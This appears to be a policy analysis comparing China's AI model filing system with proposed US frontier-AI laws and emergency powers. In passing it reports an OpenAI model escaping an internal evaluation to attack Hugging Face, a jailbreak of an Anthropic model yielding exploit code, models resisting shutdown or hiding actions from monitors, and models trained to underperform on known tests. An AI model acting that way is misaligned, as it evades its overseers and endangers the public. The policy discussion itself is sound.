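These benchmarks would miss damage in history, law or public policy, where it is most likely. The best test would be to train two copies of one model, one with the political examples and one without, and compare them on ordinary work. A Chinese developer could do this fairly easily, but has little reason to publish the result.

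### Could China's filing cover dangerous capabilities?

Zhang and colleagues propose that China use its existing system. A company's documents would include a frontier safety policy with several thresholds above the model's current abilities, and the tests would cover dangerous capabilities. Companies could run the Shanghai AI Laboratory's existing tests and report the results. Regulators could either let each company choose its own thresholds, as California does, or require particular safeguards at fixed thresholds.

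Stable rules could help safety most by making new tests easier to introduce. Chinese companies already know which office to approach and have staff who prepare the documents, so adding a test would take less work than setting up a new agency. Officials can also keep a service offline until they are satisfied, a power that California's law does not give its regulators.

Officials seem to be moving in this direction. TC260, the committee that wrote the national standard, also published the AI Safety Governance Framework with China's computer emergency response team. Version 2.0, from September 2025, lists the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control among its risks, and adds preventing loss of control to its principles. It warns that models absorb knowledge about such weapons during training. It also introduces a way to grade risks by where and how widely a system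 is used and how intelligent it is, which could form the basis for stricter tests of the most capable models.

The framework is not binding, though. In a February 2024 draft of its safety requirements, TC260 told developers to pay attention to models that could copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons, but the standard that took effect in November 2025 has no numerical test for any of these abilities.

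Hacking may be the easiest place to start. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute, reported on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two as high risk. One concern was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code. Graylin thinks Chinese officials would respond better to proposals about criminals who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks than to ones about machines escaping control.

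It is doubtful whether the regulators could run such tests. An official can check a chatbot's answer about a historical event against a list of acceptable answers. By contrast, the simulated network attack that British and American evaluators used to test Kimi K3 required experts to build about 20 connected machines, and the model could use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt. Testers must also be able to tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because they gave it poor tools.

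The Shanghai AI Laboratory has much of this expertise, partly because it trains large models itself. But as Triolo points out, that means it would be evaluating its competitors. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand a company's unreleased model, or that its findings affect whether officials approve a model.

A dangerous-capability test would also make the filing harder to plan for, at least at first. Experts have not agreed on a pass mark for hacking or biology, and developers might wait longer for a decision.

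A more basic obstacle is that the filing doesn't cover models that a developer uses only internally. A developer might also publish a model's weights abroad before any Chinese official had tested it. To cover these cases, China would have to base the duty on the model's capabilities or the computing power behind it, and require the tests before anyone outside the test team could use the model.

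## Could US rules be made easier to plan for, and what would be lost?

The US government could copy much of what makes China's filing easy to prepare for without copying the censorship. Hogue-Spears argues that China adds its political controls to a filing that otherwise covers transparency, model risk, fraud and consumer harm, which concern regulators everywhere. For example, a US filing could require companies to report how often a model succeeds at hacking tasks instead of how often it refuses political questions.

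The document package would be the easiest part to copy. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that existing frameworks for frontier AI already share many elements, including a published safety protocol, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risk, so large developers already write most of these documents. Naming an office to answer questions and giving notice of changes are ordinary, nonpolitical administrative practices.

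China's published test criteria would be harder for the US to copy, because Chinese officials can go beyond the criteria and never have to issue a final refusal. A US agency would probably have to defend a refusal in court, so it would need criteria it could explain to a judge.

### Legal and practical obstacles

The First Amendment's protection of free speech makes it hard for the government to require approval before publication, which courts call prior restraint. Courts would almost certainly strike down a licence that depended on a chatbot's political answers. They would be more likely to uphold one that depended on whether a model can break into a computer network, because officials would be testing what the software does, not which opinions it expresses.

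In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to allow licensing of model releases. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. The main precedent is an export-control case from the 1990s, in which Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal district court agreed that software could be speech, but the case ended without a ruling that binds other courts.

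The First Amendment might make licensing more predictable. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that film censors must decide within a short, fixed period, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. If judges applied similar conditions to AI, a US licensing agency would have to meet deadlines, which China's filing process for AI models lacks.

The agency would also need a new statute. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher warn that even with a statute, ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI.

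Staffing is a more practical problem. The June 2026 executive order made three agencies, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), jointly responsible for the classified testing process. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

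Understaffed testers may not finish within the order's 30 days, and the Brennan Center notes that nobody knows what would happen then. A statute could settle this. If silence counted as approval, a company would know its latest possible launch date, but a dangerous model could get through because its testing was unfinished. If silence counted as refusal, the deadline would do little to help the company plan. Mark and Scher advise regulators to define when a developer acquires a right to proceed.

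When tests are classified, officials may also be unable to tell engineers without security clearances why their model failed. Many engineers at US laboratories are foreign nationals who would struggle to get a clearance.

### What the proposals would settle in advance

Mark and Scher describe a licensing system that borrows from the regulation of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. It is similar to the binding tests that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has endorsed. Before starting development, a developer would have to make a safety case, an argument with evidence that the model is safe to release. The developer would know the stages of approval in advance, but not whether its argument would convince the agency.

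The most detailed legislative proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which members of both parties introduced in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, promising developers "clear rules of the road". The bill is still in committee and being rewritten, so the details here come from the July version.

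That version divides developers by size. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. It would have to publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period. It would also have to hire a licensed verifier, which would report on the developer's safety at least every six months. A new under secretary of commerce would write the detailed rules within 180 days and review the requirements for frameworks every year. Companies would get at least 180 days' notice of any change to the size thresholds.

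So a company could plan its paperwork well, but it would find it much harder to predict whether the verifier will decide that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits and might cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. A verifier who counts only average gains and losses would pass the model if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 percent and fail it if the chance is higher. Nobody can yet measure such a small chance with much confidence, so two honest verifiers could reach different decisions about the same model.

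Other proposals leave more undecided. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a plan in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would set standards for frontier models, and government and outside testers would test the models continuously. Cantwell has not decided how the government would enforce the standards. Earlier in 2026 she co-sponsored a milder bill for voluntary tests, which could give developers published criteria without requiring them to get a licence.

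In the Senate talks that stalled in September, negotiators considered a duty of care requiring developers to design products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan reports that the senators had not settled how much power the government would have to block releases, but that a company could have challenged a block in federal court. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

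Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a narrower emergency law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. The maximum penalty for defying an order would be $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

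| Proposal | What a company would know in advance | What would stay discretionary |
|---|---|---|
| Mark and Scher's licensing system | The stages of approval | Whether the safety case is good enough |
| FRONTIER Act | Size thresholds, contents of reports and audit dates | Whether benefits outweigh risks, and when a danger is imminent |
| Cantwell's plan | NIST's standards | Enforcement, and how much extra review dangerous models get |
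| Senate talks | A duty of care and access to federal court | How much care is enough, and when officials may block a model |
| Center for American Progress's temporary power | Disclosure and court review of any restriction | When to use the power |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The shutdown controls to build and the incidents that permit an order | How severe an order is and how long it lasts |

### The case against fixed criteria

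Companies may train their models to pass a published test without making them safer. A developer that knows the exact hacking tasks could teach its model to fail those tasks while leaving it able to do similar ones. The usual response is to publish the criteria but keep the tasks secret.

Suppose the government announced that it would review any model that broke into a simulated network in at least three of ten attempts, but kept the network's design secret. A developer could build a similar network and estimate how often its model would succeed. A model that succeeded 10 percent of the time would have about a 7 percent chance of triggering a review. At 20 percent, the chance would be 32 percent. If the government instead made 100 attempts and set the limit at 30, the model with the 20 percent success rate would have about a 1 percent chance of review. The secret network might be easier or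 harder to break into than the developer's own, but the developer could still roughly estimate its risk, which it cannot do under a secret framework.

Lawmakers may also write a rule that measures the wrong thing. The AI Kill Switch Act excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Read literally, the exclusion might cover the July attack on Hugging Face, which an OpenAI model carried out after escaping from an internal evaluation. That attack is one of the clearest recent examples of the danger the bill addresses. A lawyer could argue that the structured test ended when the model escaped, but the government would have to win that argument during an emergency.

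Scheduled revisions can correct such mistakes if officials can change the part of the rule that is wrong. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would review the computing threshold of 10^26 operations at least every two years but could only raise it. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, matching a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would take about 2 × 10^25 in two years. The law would not cover the newer model, and the under secretary could not lower the threshold to include it. The bill's provision for verifiers is better, because the under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete.

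Each revision also makes the rules less stable. A developer that built its tests for one version of a standard may have to rebuild them a year later. If the revision date is fixed, the developer can at least budget for the work and avoid buying equipment just before the rules change.

The next objection is that large firms will shape any detailed standard, because they know most about the technology and can afford to attend every meeting. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged senators to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards and to make independent audits mandatory. The FRONTIER Act would bar auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and forbid payment that depends on the result. But the developer would still choose and pay its auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again would have a reason to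 be lenient.

But firms can shape discretionary decisions too. The Brennan Center cites media reports that David Sacks, who had left the White House by then, helped persuade Trump to hold back the May draft of the AI order and dropped his opposition once the administration shortened the review period. In a public rulemaking, a start-up can read what Google asked for and object, which it cannot do when an influential person phones the president.

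The most serious objection is that a model may suddenly gain a dangerous ability and officials may have only days to respond. Rules with 180-day deadlines are too slow for that. Supporters of published criteria therefore usually accept an emergency power, but want the law to state when officials can use it, how long a restriction lasts and who reviews it.

### June 2026 under an emergency power

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If the July text had been law in June, Commerce could still have acted against Claude Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June, because a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination.

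| | What happened | Under the FRONTIER Act | Under the AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No published threshold | Imminent catastrophic risk | A listed type of incident |
| Explanation to Anthropic | No specific details of the concern | Basis, restrictions and conditions for lifting them | No duty to state conditions for lifting the order |
| First review | Appeal to the head of the bureau that sent the letter | Expedited hearing, with the burden on the secretary | Petition within 48 hours, decision within five days |
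| Automatic end | None | 27 July, unless Commerce issued a final order | None |

The government would first have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent. Sacks says officials asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak before they acted, so this step might have changed little. The time limits would not have shortened the stoppage either, because a provisional order could have lasted 45 days and a final order another 90, until 25 October, while Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a commentary on the June order, describes 90 days as longer than a product cycle, so the bill's limits would not protect a model's commercial life very well.

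The stated conditions would have helped more. Anthropic would have known on the first evening what it had to do, for example, make its safeguards block the technique in Amazon's report in 99 percent of attempts. Commerce would have had to lift the order once Anthropic met the conditions, which would have made it harder to demand early access to future models in return for lifting it. But the secretary would still write the conditions and could try to include such demands.

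It is much less clear whether the jailbreak would have met the bill's threshold. The bill sets the same scale of harm as California's SB 53, which is harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion of property damage in one incident. Fable would also have had to contribute in one of three ways, and the most relevant is helping with a cyber weapon that is "not publicly available". Anthropic could have argued that other public models could produce the same exploit code. But a separate exclusion in the bill covers only information that people can get from a source "other than a foundation model", so Commerce could have replied that rival chatbots do not count.

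With this threshold, the government would also lose the ability to use its emergency power when damage is spread across many smaller incidents. If a jailbreak helped criminals carry out 1,000 separate attacks that each caused $2 million of damage, the total would be $2 billion, but officials could not use the power because no single incident would come near $1 billion. A looser trigger would let them restrict the model sooner, but developers would have less warning of what counts as an emergency.

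The bill would make this power the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could no longer use an export-control letter for that purpose. It might still be able to send a letter citing a different reason, such as keeping a useful but less dangerous technology away from foreign intelligence services.

The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied. The incidents it lists include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors or causing great harm that its developer did not intend, but not a user getting around safeguards. Officials might have argued that a jailbroken model pursues goals its developer never intended, which the bill counts as a loss of control. But if the Amazon researchers were doing structured testing, the bill would have excluded what they found.

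If the government had issued an order anyway, Anthropic could have petitioned by 14 June and had an answer by 19 June. The order would have stayed in force meanwhile, and under the bill, no reply would have counted as a refusal. Anthropic could then have asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

Neither bill would necessarily have changed OpenAI's experience that month, because there is no order for a hearing officer or judge to review when the government makes an informal request. A company that relies on officials' goodwill may agree even if it knows the government lacks the legal grounds for an order.
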